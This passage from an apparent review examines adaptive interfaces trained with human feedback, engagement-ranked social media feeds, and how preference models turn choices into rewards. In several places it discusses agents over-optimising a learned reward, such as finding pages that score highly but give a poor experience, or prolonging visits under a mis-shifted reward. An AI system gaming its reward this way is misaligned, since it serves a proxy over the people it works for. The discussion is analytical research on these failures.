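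The third stage took place in a laboratory, where each student used one application with the personal agent and the other in a fixed version. Half the groups started with the fixed version. In the trip planner, students looked for the best option for a five-day trip on a limited budget. On the course website, they added as many courses as they could afford. They then filled in the two questionnaires.

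### Satisfaction rose more than engagement

| Measure | Adaptive, mean (SD) | Fixed, mean (SD) | Difference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, 1 to 10 | 6.90 (1.11) | 5.93 (0.79) | 0.97 (0.74 to 1.20) | below 0.001 |
| Engagement questionnaire, 1 to 5 | 3.41 (0.61) | 3.18 (0.57) | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.41) | 0.016 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two versions were equal. Both results would remain significant under a standard correction for testing two outcomes, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025.

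The difference is about 1.0 standard deviations of the scores for satisfaction, which is large by the usual conventions, and 0.39 for engagement, which is small to medium. If the differences between students' two scores follow a normal distribution, the width of the intervals implies that roughly nine in ten students were more satisfied with the adaptive version, but only about two in three were more engaged. Some of the remaining third may simply have answered inconsistently.

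These scores are stronger evidence than any of the group's earlier simulation results, because the agents weren't trained on the questionnaires. An agent that had found pages with high predicted scores but a poor experience would have got low ratings from the students. There is no sign of this, as the lowest satisfaction score was 4.61 with adaptation and 3.27 without it. But with only 33 students, the experiment could easily miss a failure that affects one user in a hundred, because the chance that a group of this size includes no such user is about 72%.

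Satisfaction improved more than engagement, which is odd because predicted engagement was the main part of the reward. The students' preferences may have caused most of the improvement. They had judged the clips on usability and looks, which are close to what the satisfaction questionnaire covers but make up only two of the six areas in the engagement questionnaire. The shopping-based predictor may have helped little or even done harm. Differences in reliability can't explain the gap, because answers to both questionnaires were consistent across items (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect, was .97 for satisfaction and .90 for engagement). The role of the preferences is still a guess, though, because no students have used an agent without feedback.

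The order in which students used the two versions could also have distorted the result. A good first experience might raise the rating of whatever comes next, an effect called carryover. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that there was no carryover because the differences between the groups weren't significant, but that conclusion is too strong with only about eight students per group. For satisfaction, one group's estimated difference from the reference group was 0.88 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 1.79, so the data are compatible with no difference or with one larger than the main effect.

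However, the ratings do not suggest that carryover exaggerated the benefit. Averaged over the two groups in each order, students who started with the adaptive version gave satisfaction ratings about 0.6 points higher across both versions. If this was carryover, their good experience with the adaptive version raised their later rating of the fixed one, so the measured benefit is too small. Chance differences between the groups would explain the higher ratings equally well.

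### What could have caused the improvement

Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues compared an interface that adapted using personal feedback with a fixed one. They argue that the fixed baseline isolates the contributions of reinforcement learning and human feedback, but it can only show their combined effect. An adaptive agent without human feedback might have done just as well.

The contrast with their first experiment offers some indirect evidence. If that experiment was as precise as the second, a non-significant difference in satisfaction would have to be smaller than about 0.23 points, whereas the second experiment found 0.97. The gap of at least 0.74 is more than four times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The comparison is uninformative for engagement, because the first experiment could have found a non-significant difference of 0.15. The two results would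 then differ by only 0.08, which chance could easily explain.

Even the difference in satisfaction may have causes other than personal feedback. The researchers did not randomly assign students to the two experiments, and the second group had spent half an hour thinking about interface designs before using one. These students had told the researchers what they liked and would probably notice when the page started to change. Some may have given higher ratings because they expected a page made for them, or because they had put work into it. A questionnaire can't separate these influences from the effect of the design, and the experiment did not prevent students from knowing which version they were using.

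A simpler product might also have produced the same benefit. If a student's rankings reveal a preference for a dark theme, large type and three columns, the site could apply those settings once and keep them. This would need no agent, planning or engagement predictor, and later changes wouldn't surprise the student. The fixed version in the experiment was not set to anyone's taste, so the results don't show whether the benefit came from adapting over time or from settings that suited the student.

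The case for personal agents also assumes that people want different things. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues found that differences between individuals accounted for 76% of the variation in satisfaction left after the effects of version, application and group. They take this as support for modelling individual differences. The result does justify a crossover design, because some students evidently scored both versions higher than others did, but it doesn't show that students preferred different designs. The percentage could be just as large if everyone wanted the same dark theme and a few students rated everything two points higher than the rest.

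The students' rankings could answer this question directly. If most students put the same clips near the top, the researchers could train one agent for everyone on the pooled choices, with much less feedback from each person. If the rankings differed widely, that would help explain why the experimenter's feedback failed. The paper reports the number of choices but not how much the students agreed.

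The timing of the feedback also limits what the experiment can show about over-optimisation. Because students ranked the clips before training, nobody corrected the preference network when an agent found sequences that the experimenter hadn't prepared. The final questionnaires evaluated the pages the agents chose, but only after training had ended.

Finally, each student used the adaptive version for one session. That is long enough to judge a theme or a layout but probably too short to learn where the buttons are, so a later change would have little chance to disrupt a habit. The results would therefore barely reflect the time users lose when a familiar item moves, which is the main drawback of adaptation in Todi and colleagues' menu models. But users who returned every week might also benefit more, as the agent adapted to their usual tasks.

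### Faster menus and preferred menus

The second Valencia experiment measured satisfaction and engagement but not speed. A student could have been happier with the adaptive version but taken longer to find a trip, or been less happy but faster. Even two measures of performance can give different results. With the MARLUI toolbar, people needed fewer actions but no less time.

Gaspar-Figueiredo, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *User experience with adaptive user interfaces*, studied the relation between performance and preference with 20 kinds of menu. One was static, and the other 19 drew attention to a few items that the software expected the user to need next, for example by underlining them, making them blink or rotating them. Forty people with varied backgrounds selected items while a device recorded their brain activity. Some of the adaptive menus were significantly better than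 the static one, and others were significantly worse.

This result is a reason not to treat adaptation as one thing that either works or doesn't. All 19 menus draw attention to predicted items, but they differ mainly in how they do it. An experiment with a single adaptive design, such as either of the Valencia tests, can't represent the others. Choosing the best of the 19 also requires caution. With 19 comparisons against the static menu and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about one apparent difference on each measure, unless the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The optimizer's curse also applies to the highest-scoring menu.

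Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues measured performance as the time people took to select an item, and measured preference using the choices of a separate, larger pool of people. They can therefore test whether popular menus are also fast, but not whether a particular person is faster with the menu that person likes, which is what matters for an adaptive interface.

Preference can predict speed for each user even when average preference doesn't predict average speed across designs. Suppose half of all users prefer blinking items and select 0.3 seconds faster with them, while the other half prefer underlined items and are faster with those by the same amount. If the two menus are equally popular and have the same average time, comparing the averages would suggest that preference is unrelated to speed. A designer who relied on the averages would see no reason to ask users what they like, even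 though asking would let each user have the faster menu.

The researchers measured experience with electroencephalography (EEG), which records small changes in voltage through electrodes on the scalp. They separated the signal into frequency bands and derived four measures: cognitive load, engagement, attraction and memorisation. "Engagement" here means a pattern of brain waves, not logged behaviour or questionnaire answers. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues argue that such data are more objective than questionnaires because they don't depend on people's memory or on their wish to give an acceptable answer. EEG can also follow rapid changes during a task, which a questionnaire at the end can't.

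But the signals still need interpretation, and some are as ambiguous as dwell time. The study treats stronger activity between 13 and 30 hertz as a sign of engagement in a complex task, but very strong activity in that range may mean stress or frustration. Activity between 4 and 8 hertz rises with mental strain, which may reflect sustained attention. A confusing menu could therefore look engaging on an EEG, just as a lost visitor can look engaged in a log of dwell times. The recording is objective in that users can't easily adjust it to please the experimenter, but researchers will probably have to ask people to find out whether a given wave means that the menu is pleasant to use.

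EEG is therefore most useful as an additional outcome. If an agent's pages raised questionnaire scores but left people slower and under more strain, designers would learn of a trade-off that satisfaction scores alone would not show. They would still have to decide how much speed a user should give up for a page they enjoy. Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues consider that debate far from settled.

### The missing experiment

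To find out whether human feedback improves an adaptive interface, researchers would have to compare versions that differ only in the feedback. The 2023 plan already had the right structure, since one of its three conditions was an agent that used only the prediction. Repeating it with the participants' own feedback, and comparing the two adaptive versions on the questionnaires, would be the smallest useful step. A fuller experiment would include several comparisons:

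| Version with the student's own feedback, compared with | What the difference would show |
|---|---|
| An agent that uses only predicted engagement | Whether feedback adds anything |
| An agent trained on another student's feedback | Whether it has to be the student's own |
| A fixed page with the student's favourite settings | Whether changing the page over time helps |
| An agent that uses only the student's feedback | Whether the engagement predictor helps |

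The comparison with another student's feedback is especially informative because it keeps effort and expectations the same for everyone. All students would rank the clips and expect a personal agent, but the researchers would secretly swap some of the agents. Any remaining difference would then have to come from whose preferences the agent had learned. The researchers would need students' consent beforehand to withhold some details, and would need to tell them about the swap afterwards.

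Such an experiment might need few students to test satisfaction, but many more to test engagement. Suppose half of the benefit in the second Valencia experiment came from personal feedback and the rest from adaptation in general. If scores varied as much as they did there, about 16 students would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect of personal feedback on satisfaction, but engagement would take about 170. The second experiment had 33 students, which would have been enough for satisfaction but far too few for engagement. Each additional comparison in the table would require more sessions or more people.

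The same experiment could test for over-optimisation. All 33 agents were trained for a million steps, so the results cover only one amount of training. Researchers could save each agent after 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 steps and have students use the pages from each stage in random order, without telling them which was which. If predicted reward kept rising while satisfaction peaked and fell, that would be the first sign in people of the pattern that Gao and colleagues measured with a language-model judge. If satisfaction kept rising too, designers would have some reason to think the preference model was good enough for that amount of training. Asking students to compare the pages from each stage would also provide the new feedback that the second experiment lacked, and the researchers could retrain the agents on it.

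Participants would also have to use the interface for longer. *Looking Back to the Future*, a short paper on feedback loops, notes that most research on adaptive interaction is vague about the timing of these loops or uses only simulated data. A month of ordinary visits to a course website would show whether students still liked the changes once they had learned where things were, and whether their first-day preferences still applied when exams began.

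Gaspar-Figueiredo and colleagues propose collecting feedback in real time and training shared preference models for clusters of similar users. Clusters could replace the half-hour of ranking with a few questions that assign a new student to a group. This would be a compromise between relying on the experimenter's taste alone and training 33 separate agents, so its value depends on how similar students' preferences are. Real-time feedback could reveal mistakes that did not appear in the clips, but it would give the agent a chance to influence the answers.

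## Field experiments: predicted engagement against what users say they want

In the second Valencia experiment, 33 students used each version for one session. Large platforms can compare two versions of an interface on millions of people for years. Most of them also rank content by predicted behaviour, so they have long done what the course website's agent does, on a much larger scale.

A social media feed is an adaptive interface that chooses and orders posts for each user. Some automatic selection is hard to avoid because people on Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day and each person reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Feeds usually leave menus and buttons in place, though, so experiments with them can't show how much time people lose when a familiar item moves.

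### The Bing fault

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe an A/B test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Two of the company's main measures improved, with distinct queries per user rising by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the poor results made the ads relatively more relevant.

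Bing's executives had set long-term goals for revenue per search and for Bing's share of all search queries. The bug appeared to serve both. To find out what had gone wrong with the measure, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

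A session begins with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. The number of users is not a useful measure in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many see each version. Sessions per user should go up, since satisfied people come back. Queries per session should usually go down, because people want an answer quickly, but a fall can also mean that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend minimising queries per session only if users complete their task.

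Suppose a user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each. If a bug makes the results worse, the user might need 2.3 queries per session and have only 9.6 sessions. Total queries would rise from 20 to 22.1 while sessions fell by 4%, so a team that looked only at total queries would keep the bug.

Bing made sessions per user a key part of its overall evaluation criterion, the measure it uses to decide which changes to keep. Sessions per user is a better proxy, but it is still logged behaviour. Kohavi and colleagues also assume that a better experience brings more users in later months, which an A/B test can't measure. They infer the bug's long-term harm from an analogy with a shop that raises its prices and gradually loses customers.

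A jump in revenue doesn't always mean users are worse off. Kohavi's later book, also called *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describes a new title layout that raised Bing's revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States. The increase set off an alert for suspected bugs, but it was real, and the key measures of user experience did not fall significantly. Judged by revenue alone, the bug described earlier would have looked like the better of the two changes. The book's chapter *Introduction and Motivation* points out that a company guided only by revenue might plaster its website with ads.

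### From predictions to a feed

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, draw on a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. They describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of predictions:

$$\text{score} = w_1 P(\text{click}) + w_2 P(\text{like}) + w_3 P(\text{reply}) + \cdots$$

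P is the predicted probability that this user will take the action on this post, and each w is a weight the platform chooses. Full versions often have hundreds more terms. "Engagement" here means logged actions on a post, including time spent looking at it.

According to *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention, meaning that people keep coming back, and value these actions mainly as a means to it. They would give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. The ranking score therefore stands in for the results of a launch test, which usually runs for one or two weeks, and those results stand in for retention over the following months. Retention is itself only a rough sign of how people feel about the platform.

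Choosing the weights is difficult. Experiments that measure retention have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Existing logs are more plentiful, but people who reply a lot differ from people who don't in ways the logs don't record, and those differences may explain why frequent repliers stay.

Even so, ranking by predictions clearly increases use. Several platforms have kept a random group of users on a roughly chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Cunningham and colleagues report these results:

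- In a Facebook experiment from 2018 or earlier, time spent had fallen by 3% after 10 days and was still falling when the test ended.
- In experiments in 2020, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.
- Twitter users in a chronological group that began in 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others.

The normal feeds include many terms besides engagement, such as penalties for low-quality posts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement. It also can't show whether people found the extra time worthwhile.

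### What Twitter users said about their feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each participant, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

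The table gives the difference between the two sets in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean more of the outcome under engagement ranking.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | 0.06 | −0.18 |

All six differences are statistically significant, but the overall gain in stated preference is tiny. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a tweet chosen by the engagement ranking would be rated higher than a chronological one only about 52% of the time. For political tweets the figure is about 45%, so people would have been slightly happier with the newest political tweets than with the ones the algorithm picked.

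The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were more partisan and more hostile to people's political opponents, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their algorithms for retention. Participants did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

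Twitter's internal tests had already shown that engagement ranking increases the time people spend on the platform. So for political tweets, use and stated preference conflict, as they can in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a considered self. The audit doesn't prove that model right, since some participants may have enjoyed the angry tweets but told researchers otherwise because disapproval seemed more respectable.

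Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent, and −1 if the participant did not want to see more like it. The new feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It had less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness.

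As a side effect, the feed built from stated preferences contained fewer tweets from the other political side, which accounted for almost all of the fall in partisanship. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from their feelings after the engagement ranking. A feed built from stated preferences could therefore be more pleasant but more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without making the feed more one-sided, which suggests that a second criterion can correct some of the side effects.

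This part of the study was exploratory, and nobody used the third feed, so the results can't show whether it would make people visit more or less. The pool had only about 20 tweets, half of them already selected for engagement, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey.

### Replies are not likes

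Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest that part of the problem is which actions a platform counts. In September and October 2024, they collected the feeds of 715 X users in the United States. They used a language model to label the values posts expressed, such as caring or tradition, and compared those with the values users said they held.

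Users tended to follow accounts that expressed their own values (average correlation .30), but the values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with theirs (−.15). In a replication, the latter correlation was again negative for Democrats (−.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (.04), so the result for Republicans is uncertain.

Likes and reposts correlated fairly well with people's stated values (.22 to .41). Replies barely correlated with them (−.07 for Democrats and .06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply to argue. According to Epstein and colleagues, X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

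In a hypothetical example, a platform gives likes a weight of 1 and replies a weight of 27. Post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154. Post B has a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, so it scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The platform shows B first, although the user is five times as likely to like A.

The explanation is plausible but rests on little data. The researchers had 961 labelled actions from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement actions were replies. If that share holds for the labelled actions, about 65 of them were replies. Epstein and colleagues say that their proposed feedback loop, in which arguing with posts brings more posts to argue with, still needs a causal test. If they are right, a platform could improve its feed by reweighting the behaviour it already records, without surveying users.

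### Adding surveys and quality scores

Most platforms use signals other than engagement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who sees it, from surveys about particular posts, such as "Is this post worth your time?" Five of the seven platforms at their workshop used models that predict survey answers.

Platforms have to predict survey answers because very few people see a survey about any given post. Meta (2026) calls such answers "extremely sparse". One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about .2 with people's actual answers, which makes them a much weaker signal than the actual answers Milli and colleagues used. If a platform keeps the half of a large pool of posts that people rated highest, the average answer rises by 0.80 standard deviations, assuming the answers are normally distributed.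 If it chooses posts using predictions with a correlation of .2, the average rises by only 0.16 standard deviations.

The predictor can still be useful. A platform has thousands of candidate posts, and keeping the 1% with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by 0.53 standard deviations if the correlation held at that extreme. Single answers are also noisy, so the predictor may track people's lasting preferences better than the correlation of .2 suggests. But searching through thousands of posts also makes it more likely that some of those selected are badly overrated.

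Facebook has tested several signals of this kind, and Cunningham and colleagues collect results from its internal documents. Adding predicted "worth your time" answers to the ranking of political posts reduced views of misinformation by 12% in a 15-day test. In another test, Facebook predicted dislikes from negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. "Worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8 to 10%.

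Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more recent example, from Facebook's short videos. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. The scale has five points, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). A model then predicts everyone else's answers, using existing predictions of behaviour as inputs. It can learn, for instance, that a long viewing time means a good match for a cooking video but not for footage of a car crash.

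Lakhani (2026), in *Meta’s New Reels Algorithm Prioritises “True Interest” Over Engagement*, reports Meta's precision figures as 48.3% for the older signals and 63.2% for the survey model. Precision normally means the share of positive predictions that are correct, which here would be the share of videos marked as a good match that really are one. Social Media Today gives the same starting figure but a later one of more than 70%, which may be for a different measure.

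Either figure describes the predictor, and a model trained on survey answers should be better at predicting survey answers. Meta's more important claim is that the change increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. Meta has an interest in reporting success, but the claim is useful because Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence in 2024 that such surveys improve retention. Several platforms had told them privately that some of the platforms' survey models were correlated with retention.

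### Short tests and long ones

When a company removes something engaging from a product, people often use the product less at first. Whether use recovers depends on how long the company waits. In an experiment described in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), Facebook sent some users only a few notifications. The data scientists suspected that more satisfied people would eventually use the site more, so they continued the test for a year. Use slowly recovered and ended up higher than with the usual notifications, and satisfaction also rose.

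Cunningham and colleagues report two similar reversals, one at YouTube and one at Facebook. Facebook did the opposite and removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Less use | More use after a year |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time up after three months |
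| Facebook removes some quality scores | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Less activity after two years |

A one- or two-week launch test would probably have led to the wrong decision each time, even for a company that cared only about use. As *Push Notifications* explains, fewer notifications may help in the long run partly because people who receive too many turn them off, and the company then permanently loses a way to reach them.

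These cases don't show how often short tests mislead, because companies and journalists are more likely to describe a surprising reversal than a change that lowered use in the first week and kept it low. The chronological feeds, for example, kept people's use of the platforms low for months or years.

A better measure sometimes makes a long wait for results unnecessary. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram stopped choosing notifications by the probability of a click and began choosing them by their estimated effect on what the person did. Suppose one user clicks on 40% of notifications but would have opened the app anyway in nearly all those cases, so a notification adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of a visit. Another user clicks on only 10%, but each notification adds 8 points. A model that predicts clicks would send the notification to the first user, while a model that estimates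 the causal effect would send it to the second. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications this way, with no decline in engagement.

Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that made notifications more varied. The system sent fewer notifications and raised engagement rates. But a higher rate is weaker evidence than higher use. If people go from opening an average of 2 notifications out of 10 to 1.5 out of 5, the rate rises from 20% to 30% while the number of visits falls.

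### The case for engagement

The main practical argument for engagement is the amount of data it provides. Users produce signals on every visit without extra effort, and a platform can use these to distinguish people with very specific tastes. With one survey answer a month, a platform would need years to learn that someone likes videos about repairing old radios but not old cars.

Politeness also distorts behaviour less than it distorts survey answers. Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people rarely give anything but a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once offered "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding" as four of its five options, apparently to get useful differences between answers. People also often give significantly different answers when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. A company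 can choose the question to suit its purpose. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

People also rarely use settings to say what they want. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control over ranking other than choosing whom to follow. This is poor evidence that everyone else is content. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

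Platforms usually show surveys to a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users produces most of the engagement, so surveys are the fairer measure in that respect. Respondents may still be unrepresentative, because people choose whether to answer, and those who do may be more patient or more annoyed than those who scroll past. Several platforms have also found that a model trained on survey answers can work well for cat videos and badly for politics.

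Engagement is easier to distort through deliberate manipulation than through politeness. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators based mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia ran many of the most popular pages for African American, Christian and Native American users. They had built their audiences by reposting content that had already attracted a lot of engagement, a large-scale example of adversarial Goodhart.

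The strongest evidence for engagement is its link with retention. People on algorithmic feeds come back more often, and the effect lasts. Workshop participants thought that actions that take effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking, predicted retention best. Who engages also matters. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that appealed to people across the political spectrum tended to be much higher in quality than those that appealed to only one side.

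Defenders of engagement can reasonably argue that returning to a platform over several years is a more serious judgement than a quick answer to a pop-up question. That argument is strongest when people can easily leave, and weaker for someone whose friends all use the platform or who opens it out of habit. Milli and colleagues want platforms to keep using engagement but give more weight to stated preferences.

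### Measuring use and well-being together

Few experiments measure both how much people use an interface and how they feel. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured both in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep using that feed for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

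Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Engagement is a composite of survey answers about how people used X. Among those who had used the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological feed lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not significant. Neither change significantly affected well-being.

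We would expect an algorithm that optimises only the proxy to increase use without improving well-being, but the experiment is too small to establish that this happened. Only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological feed. If they were split evenly into two groups, a simple comparison would reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 standard deviations or more. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes in ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting an effect of 0.05 would take about 6,300 people in each group.

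In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. A survey of 100,000 people compared users of the new ranking with a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were equally large, the survey was big enough to detect an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations. The new ranking did increase the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with the platform, by 0.5%.

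Narrower outcomes are easier to change. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change measurably. This is a reason to survey people about specific experiences that an interface can plausibly affect within weeks, such as unwanted messages from strangers.

Another difficulty is that an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss its lasting effects. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, switching the algorithm on moved people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not move them back. People had started to follow conservative activists whom the algorithm had shown them, and they kept following them on the chronological feed. The chronological feed in Milli and colleagues' audit may also have reflected the algorithm's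 earlier effects, since Twitter's ranking had probably influenced whom participants followed.

Use can also fall because an interface does what people want. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* reports a randomised trial of an app that showed people a full-screen reminder after a period they had set themselves, such as ten minutes on Instagram. Their social media use fell by about 29 minutes a day, and they liked being able to adjust the reminders. A platform that used time spent as its reward would have counted this as a failure.

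The averages in all these experiments can also hide harm to a few people, as in Williams and colleagues' chatbot simulations. Videos about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user.

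## What ratings and comparisons measure, and a case in which they misled

A survey answer or a choice between two clips reflects a person's experience more closely than a count of clicks does, but it still has errors. People get tired, interpret the same question differently, and rate things before they know how those things will turn out. They also tend to like being told they are right. A reward model trained on their answers learns these tendencies along with their preferences.

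### From choices to a reward

To turn comparisons into a reward, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians. Each option has a score r, and the probability that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make people's choices as probable as possible. Suppose students choose a three-column page over a two-column page 75 times out of 100. The three-column page then scores higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If students also choose the two-column page over a one-column page 75 times out of 100, the three-column page scores 2.20 higher than the one-column page. The model then predicts that students would choose the three-column page over the one-column page 90 times out of 100, although nobody has compared those two pages. When there are too many pages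 to score separately, a neural network computes each score from the page's features. For a clip of a changing page, the score is usually the sum of the rewards for each step.

The model infers how strong a preference is from how often people go against it. A student who picks larger type every time may find it slightly nicer or may be unable to read anything smaller, and the choices alone can't show which. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that even unlimited error-free comparisons of outcomes can fail to show which action is better. Suppose a risky action wins 11 points or loses 10, with equal chances, while a safe action gives zero. The risk is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the win were only 9. Someone who never makes a mistake would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases.

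Adding the same constant to every reward also leaves the predicted choices unchanged, provided the clips are equally long. This is harmless when an agent only picks a page, but it matters when the agent can affect how long a visit lasts. Suppose the true reward is −1 point for each minute a student spends on the course website, so the agent should help the student finish sooner. A reward model that adds 2 points to every minute fits the comparisons just as well, but it gives +1 point per minute, so the agent gains by prolonging the visit. Knox and colleagues found that reward learning failed badly in their experiments until they corrected for this.

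### Judging outcomes or decisions

A person who compares two clips may judge what happened in them or how sensible the decisions were. Most reward learning assumes that people judge what happened, measured by the sum of the rewards in each clip, or partial return. Knox and colleagues propose using regret instead, which measures how far the decisions fell short of the best ones available. In their example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return because the car has lost nothing so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second, which has the lower regret.

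To test this, the researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move the van makes costs money, reaching its destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep loses $50. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

They scored each model by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.69, while the partial return model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the choice made. The regret model described people's choices better than the partial return model, but neither predicted them well.

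The difference mattered most when there was little feedback. Rewards based on regret produced near-optimal driving more often than the other kind when learned from roughly 20 to 90 choices, but both kinds always produced it with 180 or more. An adaptive interface that asks each student only a few questions has similarly little feedback.

For instance, one clip might show a crowded page becoming clear and another a clear page becoming crowded. If each state lasts as long in one clip as in the other, their partial returns are equal. A student who prefers the first clip is probably judging the direction of the change. A reward model fitted on the assumption that the student compared partial returns can fit this preference only by rewarding some other difference between the clips, such as the colour theme.

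### Training people and rewording the question

Designers can try to get people to choose the way a preference model assumes, instead of picking a model that fits how they already choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried this in randomised experiments with the delivery game, reported in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They taught every participant the true rewards so they could check whether the reward learned from people's choices was right.

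| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices closer to partial return? | Choices closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant figure beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

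In the last experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked some people a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" They asked others either which path had "better immediate outcomes" or which reflected "better decision-making". They describe the effect of wording as relatively small, and it was also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, they asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider expected outcomes. This didn't significantly move choices towards the model based on expected outcomes, but it did move them towards the one based on regret.

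The p-values may overstate the evidence because the tests compare individual choices, and about 50 choices from each of nine people are not 450 independent observations. One or two unusual participants could account for a small difference.

Closer agreement between people's choices and a model usually led to a better learned reward, but not always. People trained to calculate partial return followed it closely, but the reward learned from their choices performed worse than the reward learned from the untrained group's choices. The researchers attribute this to the fact that partial return cannot identify the right reward, as with the added constant.

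The wording of questions matters for interfaces too. The Valencia students judged clips on usability and looks together, and separate questions might have given two different rankings. Training students to answer as an algorithm expects would be riskier than in the delivery game, because nobody knows a student's true reward, so nobody could check the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their answers because they knew they were training a system.

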